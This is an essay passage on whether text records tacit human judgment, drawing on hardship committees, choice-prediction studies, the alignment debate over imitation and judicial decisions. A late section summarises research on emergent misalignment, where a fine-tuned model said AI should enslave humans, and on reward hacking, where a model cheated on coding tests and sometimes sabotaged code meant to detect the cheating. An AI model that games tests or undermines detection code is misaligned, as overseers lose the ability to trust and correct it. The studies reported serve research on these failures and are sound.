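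The puzzle also has no clear connection to closed conversations among experts. Many people have written that goats give milk and that cars are useless without fuel, so the models had surely learned this and failed to use it. Collins and Thorne call this kind of failure *overshadowing*, where so much text repeats one answer that a model gives it even when a detail has changed. In one of their examples, a cat was already dead when someone put it into the box, but GPT-4o gave it a 50% chance of being alive. They acknowledge that the apocalypse result could be another case of overshadowing. If it is, the models failed because there was too much writing about Monty Hall, and the experiment doesn't show that anything was missing from the text.

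One of their observations counts against their explanation. Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. The authors call this success a puzzle, since it is hard to believe that many people had discussed this version online.

Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once people have discussed their paper, or sooner if developers intervene. But a model might also solve it because it reasons better, so success wouldn't show who was right. A fairer test would be to keep writing new variations, leave them unpublished, and try them on older and newer models. If Collins and Thorne are right, the newer models should do no better. Their paper reports no such comparison, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

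Collins and Thorne claim more broadly that models fail as soon as they meet a kind of question that nobody has written about. A recent result in mathematics makes this hard to maintain without qualification. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) report that in July 2026 someone used an AI model called Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which a brief calculation can verify. Collins and Thorne can accommodate this result because they allow that machines may contribute to what they call *hypernormal* science, where everyone agrees so completely on procedures that research becomes solving set puzzles. With that exception, their claim applies only where a group is still working out what counts as a good answer, as a hardship committee always is.

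### A delay, or a gap that stays open

Any single piece of relational knowledge is missing from the written record only for a time. Physicists learned from visiting one another to shorten the laser's wire, then understood why it mattered, and then wrote about it. A model can now quickly learn from the literature what physicists once had to travel to find out. But Collins and Thorne stress that scientists keep developing new tacit knowledge as they try new things, so the literature always lags behind what working scientists know.

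How far written text lags behind a group's know-how depends on whether anyone gains by writing it down. Physicists compete for credit and publish quickly, even if they hold something back. Their reasons for ignoring a fringe paper took longer to reach print, because nobody earns credit for explaining why they didn't read something, and a sociologist had to ask. Members of a hardship committee have even less reason to publish how they decide. Collins and Thorne say their argument applies to every kind of knowledge, and that science is just easier to study. For aims that are hard to measure, the delay may be much longer than in physics, and if the people retire before anyone asks, their know-how is never written down.

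Much of the obstacle is access rather than a limit on what text can hold. Collins and Thorne themselves count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of their conversation. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without becoming one, and learned mainly by talking to them. In a 2006 test, physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of an expert in the field, and mostly couldn't tell which were his. If talk could teach him that much, transcripts of the same talk might teach a model a good deal. Employers who record their staff at work will produce some transcripts of this kind.

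Collins and Thorne agree that models could learn from speech, but they have two reservations. Collins thinks he still lacks something the physicists have, because they trained in physics as a whole before they specialised. A model would need to learn in the same order, and transcripts alone wouldn't provide that. They also think that learning from everyone's speech would be dangerous, because science depends on expert groups that control who takes part in their discussions. Someone would have to choose whose speech to record, and would need some of the physicists' judgment to choose well.

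Collective knowledge is also difficult to capture because it changes. A model trained on every hardship decision up to 2010 might have learned what that year's committees thought a student needed, but it would be wrong about whether a student needs a phone today. Training it on new decisions would correct this, if committees released them. A committee could also let someone record its meetings, but members who know there will be a transcript may share their doubts about the laptops only in private.

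## What a text predictor can and cannot recover, 2013 to 2026

For decades a programmer could automate a task only by writing down every step, so people kept the work whose steps nobody could state. The economist David Autor named this obstacle in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) and used it to explain why employment had grown in well-paid and badly paid jobs but shrunk in between. Many bookkeepers and factory workers followed procedures that a program could copy. Managers relied on judgment and cleaners on knowing how to get around a cluttered room, and neither group could turn these skills into instructions.

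Autor saw two ways around the obstacle. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until rules were enough, as when a company lays out a warehouse to suit its robots. Or they could use machine learning, in which a program works out a pattern from examples. It is very hard to write a rule that picks out all chairs and only chairs, but a program can learn to recognise them from labelled photographs. People who can't state the rules they follow still produce examples that such a program can learn from. Autor was cautious about how far this would go, noting that some researchers suspected such programs would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

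Ryle's clever chess player taught others maxims, but a program can also be trained on recorded games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver and colleagues (2016) at the AI company DeepMind trained a program on about 30 million positions from games between strong players of the board game Go. It learned to predict the next human move 57% of the time. Go players often choose a move by a feel for the position that they can't explain, so the records evidently held some of that feel. But a game record contains every move, whereas a committee's archive leaves out a lot. The full system, AlphaGo, also improved by playing against itself, with winning as the measure, and a hardship committee has no such score.

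### What next-word training rewards

For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the answer is the piece that comes next. If a text consists of the pieces w₁ to w_N, pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make this number as small as possible:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)]

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability the model gives to the second piece after the first. Each piece adds a penalty, which is larger the less probable the model made that piece. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

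The loss falls whenever the model learns a pattern that helps it predict the text, even if nobody has stated the pattern. Suppose half of all applicants to a hardship fund ask for a round sum, and the committee rejects 40% of those applicants but only 20% of the others. A model that ignores the sums does best by always giving rejection a probability of 30%, and its average loss on the word that announces the decision is 0.61. A model that uses the sums can give 40% and 20%, which lowers the loss to 0.59. Training favours the second model even if no committee member is aware of the pattern. But the gain is small and affects one word in a whole file, so a model that has seen only a few such files may never learn the pattern.

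Grammar is the best evidence that a text predictor can recover know-how people can't state. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, says there is "fairly robust" evidence that language models learn and represent grammatical rules. But grammar is an easy case, because every sentence anyone writes is an example of it.

### A thousand cases and 455 entries

Exceptions are harder to learn from text if people avoid writing them down. Suppose a committee decides 1,000 cases, following its published rule in 900 and quietly making an exception in 100. The secretary writes up half of the ordinary cases but only 5% of the exceptions. The archive then holds 450 ordinary cases and 5 exceptions, so exceptions make up 10% of the committee's decisions but only about 1.1% of the written records.

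The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training pushes the model toward 1.1%. A model that started at the true figure of 10% would have an average loss of 0.13 when predicting whether an entry is an exception, compared with 0.06 for a model at 1.1%. Training would therefore move it away from the committee's true rate.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more often the secretary writes up one kind of case than the other:

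odds of an exception in the text = odds in practice × (share of exceptions written up ÷ share of ordinary cases written up)

In this example the odds in practice are 1 to 9, and the secretary is ten times less likely to write up an exception, so the odds in the text are 1 to 90. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't change the odds in the text. Ten such committees would leave 50 exceptions among 4,550 entries, which is still 1.1%. A model could learn from those 50 entries what sorts of exceptions committees make, but it would still greatly underestimate how often they make them.

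Someone who knew how often the secretary wrote up each kind of case could infer the 10%. Those rates would have to come from another document, such as an inspector's comparison of the minutes with the payments.

### Right decisions with the wrong reasons

Now suppose the secretary keeps all 1,000 application forms and records every outcome, but justifies each exception with a reason taken from the rule. The committee pays the student who refused the loan on religious grounds, and the secretary writes that the student had no other source of funds. If students mention their religion on the form, a model can learn that applicants like her get grants, because this helps it predict the outcome. It will also learn to add that they had no other source of funds, because that explanation comes next in the minutes.

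Such a model would decide as the committee does, then give the committee's misleading reason. Someone who read only its reasons would think it applied the loan rule strictly. The order of the text can also matter, because developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers. If the model starts from the published rule, it may refuse a loan that the committee would have approved.

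In this version, the model can learn the exceptions only because the forms record what prompted each one, which a phone call to a tutor would not. The example also assumes that somebody releases the forms and decisions, but hardship committees rarely do. Courts publish many of their decisions, so researchers have been able to run such tests on legal cases.

### Two committees with the same archive

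In the first version of the example, the committee made 100 exceptions and wrote up 5. Suppose a second committee decides 910 cases, follows its rule in 900 and makes 10 exceptions. Its secretary writes up half of each kind, which gives 450 ordinary cases and 5 exceptions. The first committee makes an exception in one case out of ten and the second in about one out of ninety, but their archives may be identical. If so, nobody can tell from the archives which committee is which, however much computing power they have.

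Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why more text wouldn't help. If A and B are the two practices, then

P(A | text) ÷ P(B | text) = [P(text | A) ÷ P(text | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

The last ratio is the odds the reader gave the two practices before reading. If both practices are equally likely to produce any given text, the ratio in square brackets is always 1, and the reader ends with the odds she started with, even if she reads another century of meeting minutes.

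This limit applies only to this kind of text. A published count of applications would distinguish the two committees, because one had 1,000 and the other 910. A reader might also have learned from the memoirs of people on other committees that quiet exceptions are common. The memoirs would then be evidence for the first committee, and the minutes would add nothing.

The limit does less harm when the writing is itself the practice, as in tutoring by message. If two tutors would send the same messages to every student, their students get the same teaching, whatever the tutors privately think. When the text only reports a practice, a model asked to decide a case must still answer. If the text fits two different practices equally well, the answer will depend on the model's design, on accidents of training, or on what human raters preferred in post-training.

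### What writers leave out because everyone knows it

The invented secretary left out exceptions because they were awkward, but writers also leave out ordinary things because readers take them for granted. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called the general problem *reporting bias*. They were writing about programs that gathered common knowledge by counting what people had written. In a very large collection of web text, "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed" or "blinked", so a program that used such counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

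This text contains too many exceptions, whereas the committee's archive contained too few. Applying the same correction to both would make one of them worse, so a model has to learn to identify the kind of writing.

Language models do more than count statements. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi's *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020) found that the models of the time judged the plausibility of common but seldom mentioned things better than simple counts did. A model can learn that people breathe from the sentences that would make no sense if they didn't. But the same models overestimated very rare things, and in that respect made the bias in the text worse.

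Writers may also leave out bodily experience. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from several language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some questions had little to do with the senses or movement, such as how pleasant the thing a word referred to was. Others asked how strongly people experienced it through a sense such as touch or smell, or by moving a body part such as the hands or feet.

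The models matched people best on questions with little connection to the body, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on ratings related to sight, which suggests that part of the gap came from information missing from text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because those models differed from the others in other ways too.

Hardship committees read forms and rely mainly on the kind of knowledge the models recovered best, so Xu's results suggest that a text predictor would miss less of their judgment than of a nurse's or a carpenter's. The test compared the models with people's reports of their experience, so a model could match all the ratings for "hammer" and still miss everything a carpenter knows about using one but can't put into words.

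### Predicting what people choose

Psychologists have long studied how people choose between gambles, and they can compare those choices with an exact standard of rational choice. The usual standard is *expected value*, the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who follows it takes the gamble with the higher expected value. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems from a large existing collection, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

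The researchers asked models to predict a participant's choice, either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The table shows the correlations for two OpenAI models.

| Whose answers | With people's actual choices | With the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, at once | .60 | .41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning first | .64 | .93 |
| GPT-4o, at once | .48 | .28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | .61 | .94 |
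| People | | .48 |

Written reasoning made the models' predictions somewhat more accurate, but also made them follow expected value almost perfectly, which people's choices do not. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models to choose for themselves. Without written reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

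Liu and colleagues then asked the models to interpret other people's choices. A person picks one of several sets of objects, and the model has to infer what that person likes. On 47 such problems, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at .97 with those people had made. Psychologists had already found that people explain one another's choices as if everyone were fairly rational, even though their own choices often aren't. So the models were much better at reproducing how people explain each other's choices than at predicting the choices themselves, as one would expect if they had learned mainly from what people put into words.

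The study doesn't show that the text caused this, though. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors remove mistakes from books and articles, which makes people seem more logical than they are. Post-training may instead have led the models to calculate when they should have been predicting, by rewarding them for correct answers to mathematical problems. All five models had been through post-training, so comparing them with their base models would help distinguish the two explanations.

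Studies of newer models support part of the finding. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted the same formula to the choices of people and models in a gambling task. Two of the models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, followed the formula's expected values almost without variation, while people and the other models were less consistent. But all the models distorted probabilities more than people did, so they weren't simply more rational. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones and found that most models resembled people in their attitudes to risk and their weighting of probabilities. A simple formula described the choices of the leading conversational models less well than those of the reasoning models.

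Bini and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments first designed to reveal human biases, and found that the trend depends on the task. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but the advanced models often gave the rational answer on questions about beliefs, such as what to conclude from evidence. All three studies measured what models choose, whereas Liu's main test measured how well they predict people. A model could choose rationally and still predict people well, as a good economist might.

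### The same choice with different weights

A model that makes the same choices as people may still weigh things differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* by giving 12 recent models choices between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as two jars of jam. A sentence before the question described the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter. For example, the buyer might be treating herself after earning a small reward, or might have no special reason to buy.

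Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was for pleasure. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it in that case. The researchers had started from the theory that people do this because they focus more on quality and less on price when they see a purchase as a treat. They therefore made small changes to the prices and descriptions, and estimated how sensitive each model was to both. They could do this for 10 of the 12 models.

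Five ways of presenting the purchase gave 50 combinations of model and cue. Both weights moved in the predicted direction in only 26% of them. In 12% both moved the wrong way, and in the rest only one moved as predicted. All the models' choices favored lower prices and higher quality, so they weren't random. If the theory describes people correctly, the models produced a human pattern of choices through a different process.

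The equations that psychologists fitted to clinicians' judgments had the same limitation, since they could predict those judgments without describing how the clinicians thought. This does little harm while new cases resemble the old ones. But if rents doubled, a model that had matched the hardship committee's past awards with the wrong weights for rent and income could start to disagree with the committee.

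### Adding ten million recorded choices

If ordinary writing leaves out how people choose, developers can add records of their choices. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviewed work on predicting how people choose between gambles. It concluded that, given enough data, machine learning could predict people's decisions better than established theories, and that psychological theory might improve the predictions further.

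Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and each participant's choices. The collection covers about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. They used it to further train Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and called the result Centaur. They trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to about 0.15% of the model's own, and left the original ones unchanged.

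The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not been trained on, using the same kind of penalty as in next-word training. Llama's average penalty for a human choice was 0.58 before the extra training and 0.44 afterwards, which means the typical probability it assigned to the person's actual choice rose from about 56% to about 64%. Models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments had an average penalty of 0.56. So a model trained on ordinary text was already nearly as good as the specialists' models, and training on recorded choices made it clearly better. Centaur also did well when the experimenters changed the story around a task.

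Some of the improvement may have little to do with judgment. Each transcript includes the participant's earlier choices, so a model can improve by learning, for instance, that people tend to repeat themselves. Llama also had to infer what sort of document it was given, while Centaur had been trained on thousands like it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 0.14 came from information missing from ordinary text and how much from information that was there but hard for Llama to use. The small number of added parameters is weak evidence that Llama had already learned much of what it needed.

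Good predictions don't always show that a model learned about people from what they wrote. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) notes that the internal representations of an early Llama model predicted people's gambles poorly unless researchers trained it on human choices. The paper then describes a model trained only on artificial arithmetic problems, whose representations helped to predict people's choices. This model could apparently work out what a gamble was worth, which is part of what people respond to.

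Centaur's training also depended on experimenters who had written down everything a participant saw. A hardship committee has no comparable records, and its members respond to things that nobody put on the form. A model might still learn a good deal from a few hundred thousand of the committee's decisions, but it would learn what the committee did, including its mistakes.

### Tacit knowledge in a machine

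The tests so far compare what models and people do. Budding asks whether a model can have tacit knowledge of its own, and uses a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed for neural networks in 1990. Davies wanted something between having a rule written down inside the system and merely behaving as the rule describes. A program that sorts photographs correctly behaves as if pointed ears meant a cat, but it may behave equally as if slit pupils did. To have tacit knowledge of one rule, it needs something inside it that corresponds to that rule and produces the answers. Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that names the city where a landmark stands:

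- The network's inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- When several questions share a meaning, one common component inside the network must produce all the answers. A network that had stored each question with its own answer would fail this condition, even if it answered every question correctly.
- Inputs with a shared meaning must have some feature in common that leads the network to use that component.

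Davies thought that neural networks of this kind failed the third condition. They represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no single feature for the network to use. Budding replies that the representations need not match exactly. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related questions to the same component. A critic could object that she has relaxed the definition until language models pass, though Davies wanted the third condition mainly to secure the second, which researchers can test directly.

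They do this by changing the component. If one component produces every answer about the Eiffel Tower, altering it should change all those answers and no others. Budding draws on work by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited an early language model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to reworded questions mostly changed too, and most unrelated answers stayed the same.

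Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to reworded questions, and others affected unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) later found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the part where Meng's method had located the fact. The method may therefore not show where the model stores a fact, or the model may store it in several places.

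Budding leaves aside whether any of this is knowledge in a stronger sense. Even if it is, "tacit" here describes how the model holds the information, whereas a committee member's knowledge is tacit because she hasn't stated it or can't. Many people have written that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, yet GPT-J held that fact tacitly. The evidence from grammar is closer to what Polanyi meant, since speakers use grammatical rules they can't state.

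A model can also meet Davies's conditions and be wrong about the practice. Training on the first committee's archive could give a model a component that produces all its answers about exceptions and predicts far too few of them. Suppose a researcher found a component that lowered awards for broken laptops. She could switch it off and see whether awards rose for all laptop claims. If they did, that would be good evidence that the model had a rule about laptops, but she would need to see the committee's decisions to find out whether the committee had the same rule.

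## The dispute over imitating people, 2018 to 2022

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. By 2018 some of them were arguing about whether a system could learn good judgment through *imitation*. In imitation, developers train a system to produce what people would write or do, instead of whatever scores best on a measure. These researchers were interested in imitation because they expected training by score to go wrong.

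### Goals that trial and error can reach

In March 2019 Christiano, then at OpenAI, explained why he expected this. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. The same method suits any goal people can easily measure over a short period. It doesn't suit the goal of helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody will soon find out whether her election led to the kind of society he wants. To help him, people have to understand why their advice is good.

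Christiano lists several such pairs of goals, including persuading someone versus helping her work out what is true, and reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime. Institutions already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap because a machine can search through far more strategies than people can. A police force that aims to reduce complaints might eventually do so by suppressing them. People could correct the measures for a while, but he thinks this would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it over to more trial and error.

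Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, uses fairness as an example. Some American police departments used prediction software that was biased against people of colour, and Clarke says nobody knew how to design software that pursued fairness. A department with crime targets and a limited budget did better by using the software than by hiring staff to think about bias. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked whether people would, on reflection, really prefer higher crime, higher costs and only human bias. Clarke conceded that software with an easy target might sometimes be the better choice. This matters for imitation too, because a system that faithfully copied police officers would also copy their biases.

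*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises the objection that people have abandoned bad measures before. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving many planning problems in the late 1940s, used it to plan his diet. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. But 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously not a sensible diet, whereas a hardship committee that relied on a bad measure of need would produce a list of awards that looked ordinary.

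### Copying people instead

Dantzig could rely on common sense that he had never put into his equations, and some researchers hoped that a system could learn common sense from people. In a discussion on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, one participant wanted a person to reject plans with huge side effects, so that the system would learn to avoid such effects without needing a list of them in advance. Similarly, a system that learned to act like a conscientious police officer might help prevent crime without anyone having to measure prevention.

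Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was much more doubtful. Christiano had proposed having many copies of a system that imitates a person work together on a problem too hard for one of them. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky called it "a pretty huge ask" for an imitation to be faithful enough to preserve the person's intelligence and goodness. He added that it would also have to remain good as part of an enormous bureaucracy of copies.

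A reader called Eli summarised his argument as a dilemma. An exact imitation of a person would require enormous computing power and a system that was already superintelligent, so it would arrive too late to help. An inexact imitation might not be very intelligent, and if it was, it might do what the person does but also unsafe things the person never would.

The first half of the dilemma depends on exact imitation being harder than outdoing someone. The notes Eli posted include an example from the board game Go. Copying the style of the master Shuusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him, because there are many ways to play better than he did but only one way to play exactly like him.

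### The exchange of 2022

The argument resumed in 2022, when language models could already answer simple moral questions. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger mostly defend MIRI's earlier work on another subject. But they add that MIRI, too, would have predicted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could give the approved answers to simple word problems about ethics. They say they never considered this the hard part of alignment.

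Christiano partly agreed in the comments, but he thought progress in language models had made Yudkowsky's 2018 view look much worse. He now expected inexact imitations of people to do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one ought to do. He thought this would probably still hold when many imitations worked together, though he called that unclear. He also recalled Yudkowsky's doubt that a system planning to rescue a grandmother from a burning house would know to mention that the plan would destroy her music collection. Christiano thought GPT-3 already understood enough about what people care about to mention it.

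Soares agreed about the music. He expected AI systems to learn a fairly good concept of what people want without much trouble, but probably not one good enough for a powerful system to pursue without limit. He thought a concept learned from examples would be closer to "what we think we want" than to what people would want if they were more like the people they wished to be. He also said that good behaviour in a weak system gave him little confidence that a more capable successor would behave well.

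Another commenter pointed out that what people say they ought to do differs from what they do. A model that imitates people as well as possible will both say that lying is wrong and lie. It will also represent every side of every moral dispute, so it may lack the consistency that people think they ought to have.

### Text, learning and action

The participants made claims about what text contains, what a model learns from it, and what the model then acts on. Several of their arguments concern more than one of these.

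| Argument | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| A faithful imitation of a good person is a huge ask (Yudkowsky) | What a model learns |
| Models already broadly agree with people about what one ought to do (Christiano) | What a model learns |
| Learned concepts follow what people think they want (Soares) | What text contains and what a model learns |
| Good behaviour may not last in a more capable system (Soares) | What a model acts on |
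| People say one thing and do another (another commenter) | What text contains and what a model acts on |

Yudkowsky's dilemma concerns how hard people are to copy, not what text contains, so it doesn't bear on whether writing records tacit judgment. It would be just as strong if every thought anyone ever had were in print. An argument in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional debate, doesn't bear on the question either, because it is about learning. One character says that language models are predictors, not imitators, and imagines training data that lists scrambled codes, each followed by the text it came from. No person can unscramble the codes, but a system that could would predict the data better. So training can reward abilities that none of the writers had, whatever the text contains about their judgment.

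Soares's objection applies to text because most writing records what people wanted at the time, and much less of it records what they concluded after thinking it over. Some does, such as successful appeals and memoirs that admit mistakes. The objection also applies to records of what people do. A film of a hardship committee's work over thirty years would show the judgments its members made, but not the better ones they might have made on reflection. Soares has found a limit to imitating people that more complete records wouldn't remove. Developers can add a description of how they want a model to behave, as Anthropic did with its constitution for Claude, but the people writing it can include only what they think they want.

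The objection about saying and doing is stronger, because it resembles Argyris and Schön's distinction between the theory people espouse and the one they use. Much text consists of what people say they ought to do. The commenter's example of a lie in a letter is more complicated, though, because lying is something a person does, and the letter preserves it. Nothing in the letter shows that it is a lie, so a model can learn when people lie only if other writing, such as a court record, exposes some of the lies. The complaint about moral disputes is about a surplus of text, since a model that has read every side needs some indication of whom to imitate.

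### What later training changes

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Jiaming Ji and colleagues trained models to behave one way, then gave them a little training to do the opposite. The models quickly lost much of what they had learned in the first round and moved back toward how they had behaved after pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. These results suggest that post-training often suppresses what a model learned from text without erasing it.

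Post-training can also bring out behavior that developers didn't want. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

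In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers examined the internal activity of models with this fault. They found a pattern that, in pretraining text, was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Apparently the model had learned about such characters in pretraining, and narrow training on bad code had made it act more like one. Training on a few hundred good answers restored normal behaviour. These experiments support Christiano's view that models learn a lot about good and bad conduct from text, but they also support the worry that what models learn doesn't determine how they act.

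*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that bears on Christiano's 2019 worry. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on coding tasks where cheating worked. It learned to pass the tests without solving the problems, a small-scale example of the gap between an easy measure and the real aim. It also began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect this kind of cheating. Ordinary training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it had to act. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

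This is strong evidence of a difference between a model's statements and its actions, though the researchers had set up the conditions for it. Milder differences appear without such a setup. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract values and a set of concrete moral violations to judge. Each model was reasonably consistent within each test, but its judgments of the violations contradicted its stated values. Both tests collect only opinions, so a critic could say they don't compare words with actions, but a hardship committee's work is to judge concrete cases. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Hua Shen and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in several other models, which first rated values and then chose between actions.

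Neither study shows where the inconsistency comes from. A model may have learned it from people, who are inconsistent too, or acquired it in post-training.

### A bureaucracy of copies

Yudkowsky's remark about bureaucracy raises a problem that perfectly imitating one person wouldn't solve. In the text of his critique on MIRI's website, he imagines well-meaning agents who together carry out a mathematical procedure that none of them understands. They can't tell whether the whole system is using it for good or evil, so a system made of good parts may still do harm. Yudkowsky's point is about motives, but it also applies to competence. If a firm's routines and a flight deck's coordination depend on how people's habits fit together, copying each person's skill may leave out what makes the group good at its job.

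Suppose a university replaces its five committee members with five copies of the best one. The copies would lose the benefit that Goldberg found when he averaged his clinicians' verdicts. If each member's error has the same typical size, the error in the average of *n* members is

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Here σ² is the variance of one member's error, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging the verdicts of five members reduces the variance to 20% of σ² if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 84% if the correlation is .8. The errors of copies of the same member may be at least that strongly correlated, and averaging their verdicts would do little to reduce a prejudice they share.

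Copying all five members separately would preserve their differences, but the adviser and the finance officer catch false claims only because their habits complement each other. A model trained on each person's reports would probably not learn how those habits work together, while one trained on the messages between them might. Even then, the copies would have to keep adjusting to one another as the work changed.

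Clarke and Shah differed on whether an institution made of AI systems would resemble a human one, though neither claimed to know. Clarke thought it might not, because people in human institutions start at the bottom and gain responsibility as they learn, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. Shah expected something more familiar, with systems that specialise much as graduates do and talk to one another in ordinary language.

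*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of several early teams of language models. Some agents withheld information that another needed or ignored what another had told them, and some teams stopped without properly checking the result. This doesn't show that copies of an experienced committee would fail, because the agents weren't imitations of particular colleagues and newer models may do better. But the agents had learned from a vast amount of writing about teamwork, and that wasn't enough to make them work well together.

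## Judges' reasons, judges' rulings and language models, 2001 to 2026

Courts publish many decisions with the judges' reasons, and fairness is as hard to measure for a judge as for a hardship committee. Courts are therefore probably the best place to compare the reasons people give for such decisions with what actually influenced the decisions. Researchers have analysed past rulings, and they have given many judges the same case, with one detail changed for some of them. More recently, they have given the same cases to language models.

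### Long lists and short rules

The law often tells judges what to consider. In England, the Bail Act 1976 directs magistrates to look at the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's character and community ties, his record on earlier bail and the strength of the evidence. In *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way* (2001), Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton looked for simple rules that would predict magistrates' bail decisions. They found that magistrates relied on a small number of cues and applied them in a consistent order, according to Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*

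Someone applying a rule of this kind checks one fact at a time and stops at the first that settles the decision. An invented example might be to refuse bail to anyone who has skipped bail before, then to anyone charged with a serious violent offence, and to release everyone else without considering community ties. As with the equations fitted to clinicians, a rule that matches magistrates' decisions well doesn't show how they decide, since a magistrate may read the whole file and still reach the same decision as the rule.

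Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006) reports a similar pattern in published opinions. When an American court decides whether one company's brand would confuse another company's customers, it works through a list of factors, often about eight. Beebe coded 331 opinions from 2000 to 2004. A few factors, such as how similar the two brands were and whether the defendant had acted in bad faith, largely decided the outcome, and the judges' findings on the other factors tended to agree with that outcome.

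Several hundred opinions together show that not all eight factors mattered, although a single opinion that works through all eight reads as if they did. The collection therefore records something that no judge had stated. But Beebe could count only what the judges had written about each factor. If a judge disliked a defendant and therefore found the two brands more alike than they were, the dislike would appear in Beebe's figures as an effect of similarity. To detect an influence that judges leave out of their opinions, researchers have to control what goes into the case.

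### One war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge also wrote brief reasons. A lower chamber of the tribunal had convicted the defendant of aiding and abetting war crimes. The two sides agreed on the facts, so the judges had to decide only whether the law covered what he had done.

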